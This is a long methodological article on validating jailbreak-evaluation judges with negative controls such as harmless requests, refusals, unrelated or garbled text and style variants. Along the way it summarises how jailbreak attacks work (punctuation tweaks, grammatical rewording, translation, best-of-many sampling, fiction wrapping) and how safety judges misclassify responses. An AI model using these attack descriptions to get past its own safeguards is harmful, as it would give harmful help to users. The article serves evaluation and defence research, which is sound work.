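- **Punctuation.** In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers supplied the first few characters of a model's answer. Two versions that differed only in punctuation and whitespace produced harmful responses to 0.2% and 42.4% of unsafe requests. This was a base model, one without the later training that turns it into an assistant, so ordinary chat models may be less sensitive.
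- **Grammar.** Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, rewrote 100 harmful requests in seven other grammatical forms and tried them on 16 models. They counted a success if any of ten attempts worked. In each model's worst form, the success rate was between 15 and 71 percentage points higher than for the original commands. Judge error probably doesn't explain this. In a sample of 120 responses, the judge disagreed with a human ten times, and in nine of those it had missed a case of compliance.
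- **Translation.** Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, translated 370 harmful requests into Chinese, much as the sham above would. The rate of unsafe answers from GPT-4o-mini rose from 7.6% to 13.5%, while the rate from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 14.9% to 7.8%.

Medicine has the same difficulty with placebos. Hunter and colleagues point out that researchers often expect a placebo to have some effect, in which case it is not a true null. Their main example is an experiment on coffee and blood pressure. Decaffeinated coffee is a good comparison for isolating the effect of caffeine, but drinking any fluid can temporarily raise some people's blood pressure. To measure blood pressure without any intervention, the researchers would also need a group that just sits quietly.

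They also describe a real study of brain stimulation that had all three groups. Some participants received a current through electrodes, some wore the electrodes without a current, and some had no intervention. The researchers expected no change in the last group, but some of its members became significantly more or less accurate on the task. Without that group, the researchers might have attributed similar changes in the other two to the stimulation or the placebo effect.

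In a sham attack, sending the plain request again is the equivalent of sitting quietly. Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some requests will flip between refusal and compliance by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Zhou and colleagues sent the plain version of each of 370 requests to two models five times at temperature 0. None went from safe to unsafe on either model, though 98% of one model's repeated answers differed in wording. Because these estimates differ so much, researchers probably need to measure the flip rate on their own models and settings.

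How much a sham's real effects matter also depends on how the study counts successes. Zhou and colleagues used four rewordings of each request, including the Chinese translation, and most of them barely changed the average rate of unsafe answers. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, 6 were statistically significant, and most of those showed a decrease. But different requests failed under different wordings. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer as originally written and an unsafe one in at least one other form. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the original wording produced unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests, and at least one of the five forms did so for 27.8%. So a single sham might leave the average almost unchanged, while a study that tries five shams and keeps the best result would find an apparent effect even with a perfect judge.

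A rise under a sham is therefore ambiguous until someone reads the responses. If they contain no more harmful help than the responses to the plain request, the rise came from the judge's error. If they do contain more, the sham was a weak attack, and the supposed active ingredient may not explain all of the real attack's success. Klerings and colleagues ran a similar check inside a model. They amplified an internal feature linked to commands, which turned every compliant answer to a harmful request into a refusal. Amplifying randomly chosen features at the same strength did so 18% of the time, a real effect but far too small to account for the main result.

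A benign control doesn't have this ambiguity, because an answer about scrapbooks contains no harmful help, however much the attack changes the target model's behaviour.

### The two conditions for a valid prompt control

A negative control prompt must meet the same two conditions as a negative control in epidemiology. First, it must have no true effect. For a benign control, this means that no response to the request under the attack can meet the success criterion. For a sham, the change must not alter the true success rate. Second, the control must share the bias of the real evaluation, so it must give the judge the same opportunities for error.

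Requests about scrapbooks easily meet the first condition, but it is harder to tell whether requests about politics do. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" requests from a published set, all meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules for one request and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. If experts can't agree whether an answer would be harmful, nobody can say that α is zero. Even on an innocent topic, the attack itself can make the answer harmful. An attack that makes the model play an abusive character might produce real abuse in an answer about scrapbooks, so researchers should read at least a sample of the control responses.

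The safest sham under the first condition is to repeat the plain request, because this changes nothing. Even adding a few spaces may be noticeably less safe, given the punctuation result.

The second condition depends on what causes the judge's mistakes. In epidemiology, a control outcome has to be detected in the same way as the real one. Núñez and Matthews therefore suggest influenza as a control for symptomatic covid-19, because the same fever and cough lead people to the same kind of test.

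When the translation attack made Vicuna restate requests without answering them, the restatements contained no refusal phrases, so a grader that only checks for a list of such phrases would count them as successes. Because this grader ignores the topic, it would also count a restated request about scrapbooks as a success. A benign control that draws the same kind of restatement would expose the error.

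OpenAI's moderation classifier is a harder case. In Wan and colleagues' data, most of its false alarms on Llama-3 were apparent refusals of requests about bombs and other weapons. If the subject matter caused those false alarms, prompts about scrapbooks would not cause any, and the control rate could be close to zero even though the classifier was producing many false successes on the real requests. A harmless question about the history of explosives would test the classifier better, but would also be more likely to draw an answer that somebody considers harmful. Epidemiologists face the same conflict when they choose between injuries and nail disorders.

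The second condition can also fail in the opposite direction. Target models refuse many harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A word list had an FPR of only 2.7% in Wan and colleagues' data, where most of the failures were probably refusals. On a set of full answers about scrapbooks, the same list would count nearly all of them as successes. The resulting FPR would be correct for those answers but would greatly overstate how often the list is wrong in the real evaluation. Researchers therefore have to compare the kinds of response in the two sets, as well as checking that the prompts went through the same attack.

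The conditions conflict for shams too. Repeating the plain request has no true effect, but it produces none of the odd formatting that might mislead the judge, so it cannot reveal bias from that formatting. A sham that reproduces the formatting has to change the prompt more, which makes a real effect on the target model more likely.

### How the success criterion decides what counts as a control

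Huang and colleagues gave their judge 100 harmless instructions, including one about scrapbooks and one about improving handwriting, along with answers GPT-4 gave without any attack applied. Both the full judge and a smaller, cheaper version called all 100 answers successful jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues reported this as 100% accuracy.

This follows from their definition of success. They reason that a model without safety training would answer malicious questions just as it answers ordinary ones, so they count a jailbreak as successful when the model understands a malicious request and answers it as fully as it would a harmless one. By that standard, a complete answer about scrapbooks is a success, and the 100 answers are positive controls, meaning responses known to be true successes. If success requires harm, the same answers are negative controls, and the same verdicts give an FPR of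 100%.

On the 330 responses to harmful requests, this judge's published scores imply that it wrongly passed 5 of 257 failures, an FPR of about 2%. When a request is harmful, a full answer usually is too, so a judge that checks only for completeness will usually be right. A full answer to a benign control is harmless, so the control would show that the judge doesn't check for harm. But the 100% would be a poor estimate of the judge's error rate on harmful requests.

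Such a judge depends on the requests being harmful, and some published sets include requests that aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues describe 160 requests by Chu and others that were meant to break the rules of major AI companies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Without any attack, models gave answers that the judge counted as successes on 31% to 52% of the set, and on as much as 94% in some categories. If the criterion requires harm, the dating-app question is a benign control misplaced among the harmful requests, and every success on it is a false positive.

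For a judge that checks completeness, a suitable negative control is a response that doesn't answer the request, such as a response to a different request. Whether that works also depends on the criterion. These are the correct verdicts on three kinds of response under four possible criteria:

| Response | Did not refuse | Fully answers the request | Contains anything harmful | Gives harmful help with the request |
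|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmful request | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Full answer to a harmless request | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Harmful answer paired with the wrong request | Success | Failure | Success | Failure |

A response can serve as a negative control under any criterion that makes "failure" the correct verdict. Refusals qualify under all four criteria, but they only test whether the judge recognises a refusal. The other two kinds of response are more demanding tests, but a researcher can't choose between them until the study's criterion has been stated.

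Studies differ a good deal in their criteria for a successful attack. Huang and colleagues list seven well-known attack papers whose criteria include the absence of refusal phrases, a direct reply to the prompt, harmfulness, and a breach of OpenAI's or Meta's policies. A control set that is valid under one paper's criteria may therefore not be valid under another's.

### Where confounding comes back

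Within a single study, researchers assign the attacks, so a negative control is mainly used to detect measurement bias. Confounding becomes a concern again when someone compares results from different studies.

One reason is that studies allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The new attack only changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. For each request, the researchers generated 392 responses and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The older attack got one response per request. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The number of attempts differed along with the attack, much as frailty differed along with vaccination, so the gap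 between 89% and 31% doesn't show which attack is better.

A control exposure can reveal this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues sent requests with no attack to another Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and counted a request as a success if any response passed. The success rate was 83%. In a large earlier study that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% on that model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone may account for much of those attacks' apparent success.

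The requests can differ as well. Before any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of Chu and colleagues' requests, compared with 5% to 19% of Zhou and colleagues'. The models and judges were different too, but an attack tested on the first set probably starts with an advantage. Zhou and colleagues point out that a safety-trained model asked to write attack prompts tends to refuse or distort the most harmful requests. If researchers then drop the requests it refused, they introduce selection bias by testing the attack on an easier set. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues produced three of their four rewordings with translation software and simple rules, which don't refuse anything.

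Logs of real conversations have the full confounding problem that epidemiologists face, because users decide for themselves when to try an attack. People who use an attack may ask for different things than other users do, and may be more persistent. If their conversations contain more harmful answers, the cause could be the attack or a difference between users. A benign control run in a laboratory can show whether the judge misreads responses to that attack, but not how the people who chose to use it differ from everyone else.

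## Which harmless controls expose which judge errors

Different harmless prompts expose different judge errors. A judge that counts any full answer as a successful jailbreak will make that mistake on both a request about scrapbooks and a question about the history of explosives, while a judge that reacts to dangerous subjects may make it only on the explosives question. A low control rate on one kind of harmless prompt therefore doesn't rule out other errors.

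Six kinds of control cover most of the false successes that jailbreak researchers have described. The first two (ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound alarming) go through the attack and the target model. The next three (refusals, unrelated texts and garbled output) can go straight to the judge, paired with a harmful request. The sixth compares two versions of one response that differ only in style. Researchers have tried most of these separately, usually to validate a judge and often without an attack. No published study seems to run all six on the same judge, so some of the likely results below come from reasoning about how a judge works.

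### Ordinary requests under the attack

The first control is a benign, everyday request, such as the one for scrapbook instructions. Nothing in the request is alarming, so if the control rate rises under the attack, the cause is probably the attack's effect on the responses.

Nobody seems to have published this exact test. The closest evidence comes from *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark that tested seven judges on responses to disguised prompts. Some of the disguises involve reconstructing a text. The median judge wrongly flagged 41.94% of safe responses when the disguise joined pieces of text together, and 32.28% when it inserted or deleted text. PolyGuard, one of the judges, flagged nearly all the safe responses to several role-play prompts. The requests behind these safe responses may have been unsafe, so their subject matter could explain some of the errors.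 Using the same prompt formats with ordinary requests would rule that out.

The prompt, rather than the response, can also cause a high control rate. According to *Who Judges the Judges?*, some judges rely on the format of the task or the user's apparent intent. An attack's wording may be enough to make such a judge score a harmless response as a success. Researchers can check for this by showing the judge the same response with the plain request instead of the attack prompt. If the control rate falls, the judge was reacting to the attack's wording.

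The judge may also not check for harm at all. The JailMeter judge, which labeled all 100 harmless answers successful jailbreaks, is one example, and the StrongREJECT rubric would probably behave the same way. None of the rubric's three questions is about harm, so a good set of scrapbook instructions could get the top score. If the control rate is close to 100% both with and without the attack, the judge probably doesn't check for harm.

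In *Behind the Mask*, Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025) had their judge score responses to harmless prompts, though without applying an attack to those prompts. They wrote 400 harmful prompts disguised as engineering problems and 100 harmless ones, and gave them to three small models. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 20 on several scales, with higher scores for safer or better responses. On the five scales tabulated for both sets, each model's average was between 18.30 and 19.96 for harmless prompts and between 8.86 and 12.34 for harmful ones. Zheng and colleagues take this gap as validation of their scoring.

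Zheng and colleagues also found some false positives. One harmless prompt asked for a short story about a friendly robot who helps a gardener. The judge correctly gave the story 20 for harmful potential, meaning no danger, but only 8 for safety awareness, 5 for safeguards and 6 for educational value, explaining that the story didn't discuss safety. Averaged over the five scales, the story scores 10.8, while the responses to harmful prompts average between 10.9 and 11.0. They keep the scales separate, but averaging them would make the story look about as unsafe as a typical response to a disguised weapons request.

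Errors this large must have been rare, because every model's published average for safeguards on harmless prompts was at least 18.8 out of 20. At that average, no more than about 8% of a model's responses could have scored 5 or below.

The harmless prompts were also simpler than the harmful ones, which weakens the comparison between the two sets. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty may explain some of the difference in content quality. A closer control would be an equally technical design problem with an innocent purpose, such as designing an irrigation pump, written in the same style as the harmful prompts.

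### Harmless requests with alarming words

XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process or how to shoot a good photograph. Its developers wrote it to catch models that refuse requests because of how they sound. Researchers mostly use it to test target models, as *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) does, but it can also test judges, because a judge that reacts to violent or criminal vocabulary will flag a harmless answer that contains it.

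Chao and colleagues used it this way when they chose a judge for JailbreakBench. They combined 100 harmless XSTest examples with 200 responses to attacks, and three experts labelled the attack responses, agreeing about 95% of the time. The published error rates cover all 300 examples together, but they still put limits on how each judge did on the harmless ones. The agreement, false positive and false negative rates fit together only if about 190 of the 300 examples were failures. If all 100 XSTest examples count as failures, the other 90 came from attacks. That gives these ranges:

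| Judge | False positives among 190 failures | Possible number among the 100 XSTest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 122 | 32 to 100 |
| HarmBench classifier | 51 | 0 to 51 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 25 | 0 to 25 |
| Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt | 22 | 0 to 22 |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 0 to 19 |
| Llama Guard | 17 | 0 to 17 |

The word list must have failed on at least 32 of the harmless examples, since the attacks supplied only 90 other failures. The *HarmBench* classifier was probably near the top of its range, because Chao and colleagues attribute its high overall rate to false positives on XSTest.

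Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, made the fewest false positives, but it also missed 60.9% of the true successes. A judge that never reported a success would pass every negative control, so a low false positive rate on controls is evidence of an accurate judge only if the judge also detects real successes.

To find out whether alarming words caused the errors, researchers need to compare the result with the one for ordinary requests. A word list works the same way whatever the topic, so it should do about equally badly on both. The HarmBench classifier's errors are harder to interpret. Its developers trained it on responses to their own list of harmful behaviours, so its training data may rarely have included a complete, relevant answer that was harmless. In that case it would flag scrapbook instructions too. JailbreakBench included no ordinary requests, so its results can't distinguish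 between the two explanations.

A low control rate can also mislead. Chao and colleagues' prompt for the Llama-3-70B judge tells it to mark any response to a harmless request as a failed jailbreak. The judge can therefore get every benign control right without reading the responses carefully. The rule doesn't help it judge responses to harmful requests, which are the ones that matter for the ASR.

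The target model can also distort this control by refusing. JailbreakBench has a separate set of 100 harmless requests, each on the same topic as one of its harmful ones. For example, it pairs a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that illegally used charitable donations. Chao and colleagues used these harmless requests to measure refusals, not to test judges. Vicuna refused 9% of them and Llama-2 more than 60%. If researchers used this set as a control, most of Llama-2's responses would be refusals, which are easy for most judges to classify, and Llama-2's control rate could be lower for that reason alone. Reporting the rate separately for requests that the model answered would avoid this.

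### Refusals and safe redirections that name the topic

Suppose someone asks a model how to break into a neighbour's house. The model declines, explains that burglary is a crime and suggests a locksmith for anyone who is locked out. The response mentions burglary, locks and breaking in but doesn't help a burglar. Researchers can collect or write responses like this and give them to the judge together with the harmful request. The true success rate is zero because none of the responses help with the request.

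This control tests whether a judge can distinguish mentioning a harmful subject from helping with it. Scrapbook requests can't test that, and XSTest prompts test it only partly, because their subjects are usually innocent. Judges do make this error. In the data from Wan and colleagues, apparent refusals made up most of the false alarms that OpenAI's moderation filter raised on Llama-3. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another case, in which the developers of an attack noticed that their rule-based judge and their GPT-4 judge both often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful, though they rarely made this mistake on other models. Such errors would make Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was.

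Some prompted judges avoid most errors of this kind. *When Do Model Internals Help?* used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge and instructed it to consider only the information in the response, not the intent behind the request. An author labelled 624 responses by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe responses (2.3%) and missed 3 of the 366 harmful ones. The safe responses probably included both refusals and other failures, so 2.3% isn't the FPR for refusals alone. Still, these results show that a judge can have a low FPR without missing many real successes.

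A high control rate from a word list means that many of the refusals use none of its phrases, since the list doesn't check for subject matter such as burglary. Rewriting the same refusals to include a stock phrase should bring the list's control rate down to about zero. If a classifier still flags the rewritten refusals, the subject matter is the more likely cause.

The length limit on responses can produce the same error, because a short limit may cut off a response that discusses the topic before refusing. Chao and colleagues let models generate 150 tokens by default (a token is a word or part of a word), while *HarmBench* allows 512. *HarmBench* reports that changing the limit could move the ASR by up to 30% when a word list was used as the judge.

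Finally, a redirection may contain real help. A reader can learn how to make a toxic gas from a warning about which cleaning products produce it when mixed. Under the HarmBench criteria, a response that only discusses or analyses a harmful behaviour is a failure, which settles many of these cases. For the rest, somebody has to read the control responses before treating them as known failures.

### A harmful request paired with an unrelated text

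If the response to a request for bomb-making instructions is a paragraph about gardening, a judge should not mark it as a successful jailbreak. A judge that does is either basing its verdict on the request or counting anything that isn't a refusal as a success. Pairing the same paragraph with a harmless request distinguishes these errors, because the verdict should change only if it was based on the request.

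The *HarmBench* researchers ran this test because they wanted judges that attack developers couldn't easily fool. They took random responses from a dataset of harmless conversations and paired them with harmful requests. In a second test, they paired each request with a harmful response to a different one. They report accuracy, and subtracting it from 100% gives these control rates:

| Judge | Unrelated harmless text | Harmful text for a different request |
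|---|---|---|
| Word list | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| GPTFuzz classifier | 3.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama Guard | 1.0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4 with a judge prompt | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 2.0% | 6.6% |

The word list misclassified most of the harmless texts, presumably because few of them contained a refusal. When it classified one correctly, the text probably just happened to include a listed phrase.

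Nearly all the other judges passed with harmless text, but the second column shows that some of them weren't checking whether the response answered the request. The GPTFuzz classifier flagged 3.7% of the unrelated texts when they were harmless and 64.8% when they were harmful, so it seems to detect harmful writing regardless of its relevance. Flagging irrelevant harmful text is an error only if the study's criterion requires help with the particular request. Llama Guard is meant to flag unsafe content whatever the request, so by its own standard it should have flagged most of the harmful texts. Its 27.2% looks better than the GPTFuzz figure partly because it misses so much harmful content.

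Some of the judgments counted as errors in the second column may be correct. The HarmBench requests fall into seven subject categories, so a random pairing will sometimes match a request about malware with a text about similar malware, which might help with the request.

The HarmBench classifier is the clearest example of why more than one kind of control is needed. It wrongly flagged only 2.0% of unrelated harmless texts, yet it made many false positives on XSTest. It probably checks mainly whether the response carries out the request, so it rejects unrelated texts but can flag helpful answers to harmless questions. Testing it only on unrelated texts would have suggested that it rarely makes false positives. The 2.0% may also understate its error rate on such texts, because the classifier was trained on responses from HarmBench's own templates, and these may have included similar cases.

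These texts came from an ordinary dataset, so they had none of the odd formatting that an attack can produce. One way to add it would be to apply the attack to the ordinary requests and pair the responses with harmful requests. For example, the judge would see a request for a bomb paired with an answer about scrapbooks in the attack's usual format. This would also work with a judge prompt that treats every response to a harmless request as a failure, because the judge would see a harmful request. No published study appears to have tried this combination.

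### Empty, garbled and mistranslated output

Some attacks confuse the target model without getting it to help. The response may be empty or contain only technical markers or jumbled words from the request. Researchers can collect such responses or create them, such as by shuffling the words of a harmless answer. A judge that marks them as successes is either treating the lack of a refusal as help or reacting to a few words from the request.

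The rare-language translation attack, which often just got the request back in English, scored 96.0% under the word list and 2.7% under the rubric. Part of this gap is probably because the rubric, unlike the word list, instructs the judge to count a response with no relevant content as a refusal and score it zero.

The trained classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used had already failed a simpler version of this control. It comes from an earlier paper on attacks that change a model's sampling settings. Chouldechova and colleagues note that that paper's team saw the classifier flag responses made up entirely of technical markers and filtered those responses out. Another study's word-list check requires a response to have at least ten characters. Either filter would remove an empty response, but a restated request is a readable English sentence and would pass both.

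Garbled output becomes a bigger problem when a study allows many attempts. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack, 100 times each. With one attempt per request, none of the three judging procedures had marked any response as a success. With 100 attempts, the word list marked at least one response as a success for all 50 requests, the classifier for 40 and the rubric for 25. One of the researchers read the responses and informally estimated that about 21 requests had at least one real success. The other responses included incoherent ones that contained words from the request.

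A judge that rarely mistakes a failed response for a success can still make that mistake on many requests if the attack gets many attempts at each one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would mark 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts each, even if every response was a failure. A control with one attempt per request would suggest an error rate of 1%. The control therefore needs as many attempts per request as the attack, and the same rule for choosing between them.

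A high control rate on this material usually comes from judge error, but there are two exceptions. A garbled response may contain a usable fragment, such as a working line of code. In a translation attack, the target model may have given real help that the translation software then garbled. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the criterion applies to the original response or the translation. Shuffled or empty text doesn't test how the judge scores a fluent response that sounds harmful but wouldn't work, because it doesn't resemble one.

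### One response in two styles

For the last control, researchers change a response's tone or formatting while keeping its content the same. They don't need to know whether the response is harmful, because both versions deserve the same verdict.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges. Specialists wrote 576 prompts on subjects such as misinformation and self-harm, and several models gave 4,606 responses to them. They then made altered copies of the responses by adding an apology at the start, a fake source, a friendly closing sentence or extra wording. Each judge compared a response with its altered copy and had to say which was safer or call a tie, which was always the right answer.

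In a second test, the two responses came from different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant altered all of one model's responses and measured how much its share of wins changed. The ranges below run from the lowest judge to the highest, and a positive number means that the change made the response look safer:

| Change | Net preference for the altered copy (percentage points) | Change in a model's share of wins (percentage points) |
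|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | −49 to +97 | −8 to +15 |
| Fake source | −48 to +2 | −8 to 0 |
| Extra wording | −25 to +8 | −2 to 0 |
| Friendly closing sentence | −17 to +10 | −1 to +2 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the judge at +97, almost always called the apologetic copy safer even though the rest of the text was identical. Nine of the 11 judges favored the apology by at least 39 points. Command R disfavored it by 49, and the larger Command R Plus was close to neutral. Judges that agreed more often with human raters weren't necessarily less sensitive to these changes, so this control is still needed when a judge has a good agreement score.

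In a jailbreak evaluation, a bias towards apologies would lower the ASR. If two attacks elicit the same harmful content but only one stops the model from apologising, that attack could appear more successful. The size of this effect is uncertain, because these judges chose between two responses and a jailbreak judge usually gives a verdict on one. A slight bias can decide nearly every comparison between two almost identical texts but rarely change a verdict of success or failure. The second column supports this, since the same apology moved the results by at most 15 points when the responses really differed.

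*HarmBench* provides some evidence on single verdicts from positive controls, in which a model was made to begin with a refusal and then carry out the harmful request anyway. The word list recognised 45.2% of them, Llama Guard 50.8%, GPT-4 89.0% and the HarmBench classifier 95.7%. The test had no matching copies without the refusal, so it doesn't show how many of the misses the opening refusal caused.

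To look for false successes, researchers could make a known failure look less like one, for example by removing the apology from a refusal while leaving it clear that the model won't help. If the judge now reports a success, it was relying on the apology. A word list will often fail this test because it checks only for particular words.

There are other reasons why a verdict might change between two versions:

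- **Chance.** At temperature 0, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant simply ran the same comparison again, while Mixtral changed none. Judging the unaltered response twice shows how many changes to expect.
- **A change in content.** Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used a language model to write the longer versions, and a rewrite can add or lose information.
- **The criterion.** Their apology also included a statement that the chatbot could not respond. If success means "did not refuse", a judge has some reason to take that sentence into account.

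Nguyen and colleagues tested how tone affects ratings of general quality, not harm. Three small models rated answers from 1 to 10, then rated versions that gave the same information in a fearful tone. The models' average ratings fell by 0.44, 0.86 and 1.95 points. Adding reasoning errors instead lowered them by 1.12, 2.00 and 4.53 points. The two tests used different questions, but for each model the drop for tone was roughly 40% of the drop for errors. The drop for tone is probably a mistake by the models, unlike the drop for bad reasoning.

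Rubrics turn ratings into verdicts, so a change of tone that lowers the convincingness rating by one point would reverse the verdict on a response that only just passes the StrongREJECT threshold.

Format may matter as much as tone. In 150 cases of another attack from the same study, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, the trained classifier counted no successes and the rubric counted 56. Without human labels, we can't tell which count is more accurate. Researchers could write the same content once as plain instructions and once as a story, and see whether the classifier's verdict changes. They would need to test harmful responses as well as harmless ones, because the classifier may be missing real successes.

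### Which judges are likely to fail which controls

The table gives the expected control rate for each type of judge or, for the last control, the likely change in the judge's verdicts. E marks results based on published evidence, most of it from tests without an attack, and R marks results based on reasoning about how the judge works. The rates assume that a response counts as a success only if it gives harmful help with the request.

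| Control | Word list | Trained classifier | Prompted language model | Scoring rubric (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request under the attack | Near 100% if the model answers (R) | Depends on the attack; near 100% for PolyGuard on safe responses to some role-play prompts (E) | 100% for one judge that checks only completeness (E); low if the prompt requires harm (R) | Near 100%, because no question is about harm (R) |
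| Harmless request with alarming words | At least 32% (E) | Up to 51% for the HarmBench classifier (E) | Up to 22% (E) | Near 100%, for the same reason (R) |
| Refusal that names the topic | Low with a stock phrase, high without one (R) | Source of most of one moderation filter's false alarms on Llama-3 (E) | 2.3% on a set of safe responses, but frequent errors on Claude 2.1 (E) | Low, because a refusal scores zero (R) |
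| Unrelated harmless text | 71.8% (E) | 1.0% to 3.7% (E) | 0% for GPT-4 (E) | Low, because irrelevant text counts as a refusal (R) |
| Garbled or mistranslated output | High (E) | High for one classifier (E) | Low if the prompt requires specific details (R) | At most 2.7% on the translation attack (E) |
| Same content in another style | Changes when a listed phrase appears or disappears (R) | May change when the content becomes a story (R) | Strong preference for apologies in paired comparisons (E) | May change through the rating for convincingness (R) |

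## How to run the check and read the result

To find out which of these errors affect a particular study, researchers have to put the controls through the same steps as the harmful requests. No published jailbreak study appears to have done all of the following, although most of the steps have precedents elsewhere:

1. State what counts as a success.
2. Write a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, matched on topic, length and format.
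3. Decide how many controls to run, and which results will count as a pass or a fail.
4. Send the controls through every attack and target model, with the same settings and number of attempts as the harmful requests.
5. Mix the control responses with the real ones and give them to the judge without labels.
6. Read the control responses that the judge counts as successes, and a sample of the rest, to check that they really are harmless.
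7. Report the control rate for each combination of attack and target model.

The evaluator chooses the success criterion first because it determines which responses are known failures. In the examples below, a response counts as a success only if it gives harmful help with the request.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests, for a total of 1,200 cases. Adding one control per request would double that total.

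### Matching the harmless requests

One of those 50 requests asks for a letter to somebody's employer making false accusations. A matched control could ask for a letter to somebody's employer supporting a promotion. Both are letters to an employer, so an attack that distorts one answer will probably distort the other in a similar way. Scrapbook instructions would be a looser match.

Researchers already write pairs like this for other purposes. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trains models to refuse more selectively, keeps the named event or institution in both prompts and changes what the user wants. The user wants a factual explanation in the harmless prompt and wants the model to persuade people in the harmful one. *Membrane* (2026), a defence for AI agents, pairs every HarmBench request with a harmless one. A language model wrote the harmless requests, with instructions to stay close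 to the originals in topic and style, and people then checked them.

Harmless requests rarely match the harmful ones completely. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tests models that operate software tools, and pairs harmful requests with legitimate ones that use the same type of operation. The paper warns that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harmful intent, because the wording and context can still differ. A jailbreak control has the same limitation. If the harmless requests are also shorter and plainer, a low control rate may only show that the judge handles short, plain exchanges well.

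Response length matters as well as prompt length. Chouldechova and colleagues note that HarmBench measured lower success rates when target models wrote longer responses, and they suspect that the judge's error rates vary with length. Researchers should therefore set the same limit on response length for both sets and compare the actual lengths.

A control that is very close to the harmful prompt can also be unsuitable, because its answer may help with the harmful request. Two people could read each pair independently and drop any control whose full answer might meet the success criterion.

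### Which request the judge sees

Most prompted judges read a request along with the response. For a control, researchers can show the judge either the harmless request that produced the response or the harmful request that the harmless one replaced.

Suppose the target model, under attack, writes the promotion letter. If the judge sees the request for a promotion letter, the response is a good answer but harmless, so the control tests whether the judge checks for harm. If the judge sees the request for false accusations instead, the letter is the wrong answer, and the control tests whether the judge reads the response closely enough to notice.

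Using both versions on the same responses helps to identify the error:

| Control rate with the harmless request | Control rate with the harmful request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The judge checks whether the response answers the request, but not whether it is harmful |
| Low | High | The verdict depends more on the request than on the response |
| High | High | The judge counts almost anything that isn't a refusal |
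| Low | Low | Neither error is common on these responses |

The StrongREJECT rubric should produce the first pattern, since it rejects irrelevant answers but includes no question about harm. A word list should produce the third pattern.

*HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for judges, pairs the harmful request with harmless responses, such as redirections to a safer topic. For unrelated material, it picks prompts whose semantic similarity to the target request is below 0.2. A cut-off like this makes it less likely that a mismatched response will help with the request by accident.

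A judge like the one in JailbreakBench fails every response to a harmless request, so showing the harmful request is also the only way to hide a control from it. In both versions, the judge should get the same instructions for controls as for real responses, not separate ones like those in *DoubtProbe*. Human judges should get controls and real responses shuffled together, since they would easily recognise a long run of promotion letters.

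Judges also differ in how much else they see, as Mu points out. The StrongREJECT template has spaces for the original request and the response, but none for the attack prompt. The GPT-4 judge in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* is told to expect a prompt and a response, and its instructions state the attacker's goal separately. Researchers using such a judge must decide what to enter as the prompt and what to enter as the goal, and report both choices.

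### How many controls to run

Suppose the judge counts none of 100 control responses as successes. Its FPR on such responses could still be above zero. If the FPR is f and the errors are independent, the chance of no false successes in 100 responses is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest FPR that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A clean result on 100 controls gives a 95% upper bound of about 3%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of controls, so 50 clean controls give about 6% and 300 give about 1%.

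When the judge makes errors, 100 controls give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Three false successes in 100 give a 95% interval of 0.6% to 8.5%, and 20 false successes give 13% to 29%. If the judge makes 5 errors in 100 controls for one attack and 10 in 100 for another, the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the true error rates may be the same.

A large study will also produce some clean results by luck. Testing eight attacks on three models gives 24 control rates. If the true FPR were 3% in every case, about one would still show no errors in 100 controls.

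### How repeated attempts multiply a small error rate

These figures apply to one response per request. Many attacks get several attempts, and the study counts a success if the judge passes any of them. Suppose every response is a failure and the judge's FPR is f. The judge correctly rejects one response with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it rejects all N responses with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that it wrongly passes at least one is therefore:

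false success rate per request = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Nguyen and colleagues give the same formula. It produces these apparent success rates when no response is a true success:

| FPR per response | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
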